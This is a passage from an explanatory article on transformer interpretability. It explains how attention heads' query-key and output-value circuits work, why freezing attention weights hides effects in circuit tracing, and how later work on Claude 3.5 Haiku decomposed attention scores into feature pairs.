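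This makes an unchanged output harder to interpret. If later layers could respond to the change, the original weights may have mattered a great deal, with other heads compensating for their loss. If the later weights were frozen, the result shows what passes through the existing connections, but the network might never behave that way on its own. Letting later layers respond is better for predicting how the model behaves after a change, while freezing them is better for tracing how information travelled in the original run.

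### Where a head looks and what it copies

Freezing is useful because an attention head does two separable things. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, write the output of a head at position i as

output_i = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

where x_j is the state at position j, W_V is the value matrix and W_O is the head's output matrix. Leaving out scaling, the head's score for position j is

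score_ij = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j

The query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, determine which positions the head attends to. The value and output matrices determine what it copies from those positions and how that affects the state at position i. Elhage and colleagues call the first pair the query-key circuit and the second the output-value circuit.

Some errors in a one-layer model show how separate a head's attention weights are from what it copies. A head can learn to attend from "in" or "at" to an earlier "keep" and raise the probability of "mind" and "bay". That helps with "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". But what the head copies from "keep" is the same whether the current word is "in" or "at", so it also raises the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind".

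The separation applies to the parameters, not to the states, since both circuits read the same x_j.

Elhage and colleagues study copying alone by running the model once to save the attention weights, then running it again with those weights fixed. If the transformer has only attention layers and normalisation is ignored, the logits are then a linear function of the input tokens. This lets them split each logit exactly into contributions from different paths through the heads.

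But freezing attention weights can hide the most important thing a head does. An induction head continues a repeated sequence. If "Aunt Sally" appeared earlier and the text has again reached "Aunt", the induction head attends to "Sally" and copies it. It can attend to the right token because a head in an earlier layer, which attends to the previous token, has copied information about "Aunt" into the state at "Sally". The induction head matches this information with the current "Aunt".

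If someone disrupts the earlier head and lets the induction head's attention weights change in response, the induction head may no longer attend to "Sally". If those weights are frozen, it still attends to "Sally" and copies it. The earlier head would then appear unimportant, even though the induction head relied on it to locate "Sally".

Elhage and colleagues explain that an earlier head can affect a later one through the later head's queries, keys or values. Freezing the attention weights leaves only the effect through values. With the weights frozen in a two-layer model, they found that paths through two heads in a row improved predictions only slightly. They point out that this measurement does not capture effects on queries and keys, which the induction heads relied on. A later correction to one of their diagrams showed more interaction between heads than they had first reported. Two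 of the induction heads also relied on a head that attended to the last several tokens.

They conclude that attention weights explain some heads better than others. Heads that act alone are straightforward to interpret. An induction head's heatmap is also informative, because it shows which earlier word the model predicts will recur. But the heatmap of the previous-token head would badly mislead a reader who didn't know how the induction head used the previous-token head's output.

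### Frozen weights in circuit tracing

Much larger models also have feed-forward layers, which aren't linear even when the attention weights are frozen. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) replaced each feed-forward layer with a transcoder, a trained substitute built from features. Each feature is active on only a few inputs and often corresponds to a recognisable concept. With this replacement, the connections between features are linear for a given text.

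Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a similar approach on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their transcoder features can write to all later layers. For each prompt, they draw a graph whose edges show how much one feature contributed to another. If a single head carries the information from position j to position i, the edge is

edge = a × A_ij × (rᵀ W_O W_V d)

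where a is the activity of the source feature, d is the vector it writes and r is the vector that the target feature reads. The attention weight A_ij is a constant taken from the original run. Longer paths multiply the weights and matrices of several heads, and the full edge adds up all the paths.

Once Ameisen and colleagues add corrections for the transcoder's errors, the frozen model reproduces the original's output exactly by construction, so the match isn't evidence that the graph is right. Without the corrections, and with attention weights recomputed rather than frozen, the largest replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts.

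Because the attention weights are frozen, the graph shows which information the heads moved but not why they moved it. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph shows that Haiku predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not how the model found the name. They also asked what year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces the answer "B" back to features around that option, but doesn't show how the model selected it over the others. They say the graphs are essentially useless for many prompts of this kind.

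A small contribution in the graph can mislead for the same reason. When Haiku completed an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the word mainly affected where the heads attended, which the graph doesn't include.

Freezing attention weights also makes some checks too easy to pass. To test a graph, the researchers suppress a feature and see whether other features change as the graph predicts. If the attention weights are frozen in this experiment too, a direct connection is almost certain to pass, because the graph and the experiment use the same fixed weights. Only the effects further along the chain are a real test. The researchers also compared how the original and replacement models responded to disturbances, but they froze the attention weights in both, so the comparison couldn't detect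 errors caused by changes in where the heads attend.

### Tracing the weights back to the states

Four months later, Kamath and colleagues added the missing part. They use sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a state as a sum of a few features, to break down the states at the query and key positions. If x_i = Σ_a p_a u_a and x_j = Σ_b q_b v_b, where p and q are activities and u and v are feature vectors, the score becomes

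score_ij = Σ_a Σ_b p_a q_b (u_aᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K v_b)

The score is the sum of one term for each pair of features, plus terms for biases and for whatever the autoencoder fails to capture. A researcher can therefore list the pairs that contributed most to the head's attention to a position. Kamath and colleagues also record how much each head contributed to each edge of the graph, which shows which heads' scores are worth examining.

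In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that carried the name combined two searches, one for any name and one for the name of an aunt or uncle. To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from the state at "Sally", but only for calculating attention scores in the selected heads. Haiku then stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt instead.

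This intervention avoids part of the objection that hand-set weights don't come from the model, because the model's own trained scoring function produces the new weights. Keys and values are calculated separately, so changing the keys doesn't directly change the vectors that each altered head copies from "Sally". But the altered keys may be unlike any that the model would produce itself, and once the first altered head's output changes, later states change too.

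For the question about World War II, the relevant heads responded to a "correct answer" feature at the option 1945. Reducing this feature at 1945 and adding it to a wrong option changed the model's answer. This explains how the heads selected an option, but only partly how the model determined that 1945 was correct. The graph showed contributions from features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but unexplained error terms obscured the connections to earlier words.

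In another example, Haiku had to say whether a banana is yellow in one prompt and whether it is red in another. Kamath and colleagues found that one group of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another group did so when they didn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries moved attention from the first group to the second and changed the answer from yes to no. The researchers had expected the model to retrieve the banana's colour and compare it with the stated colour, but they found no clear evidence of this.

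The model's answer here depends largely on which heads attend to "banana". A graph with frozen attention weights shows information coming from "banana" in both cases, but not why it leads to "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The same heads also helped check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

The method explains scores better than weights, because the softmax makes each weight depend on the scores at every position. Suppose a feature pair contributes 6 to a score of 7. If the only other position has a score of 4, removing the pair lowers the weight from 0.95 to 0.05. If the other position has a score of −2, the weight falls only from nearly 1 to 0.95. Kamath and colleagues can examine the scores at every position, but they have no automatic way to find which low scores mattered by keeping attention away from other words. Many models also rotate the queries and keys according to position, so their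 scores depend partly on information that isn't in the states.

Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, use a related method to look for low-dimensional signals that the model writes into tokens and that attention heads later use to determine where to attend. The method doesn't start from a dictionary of features.
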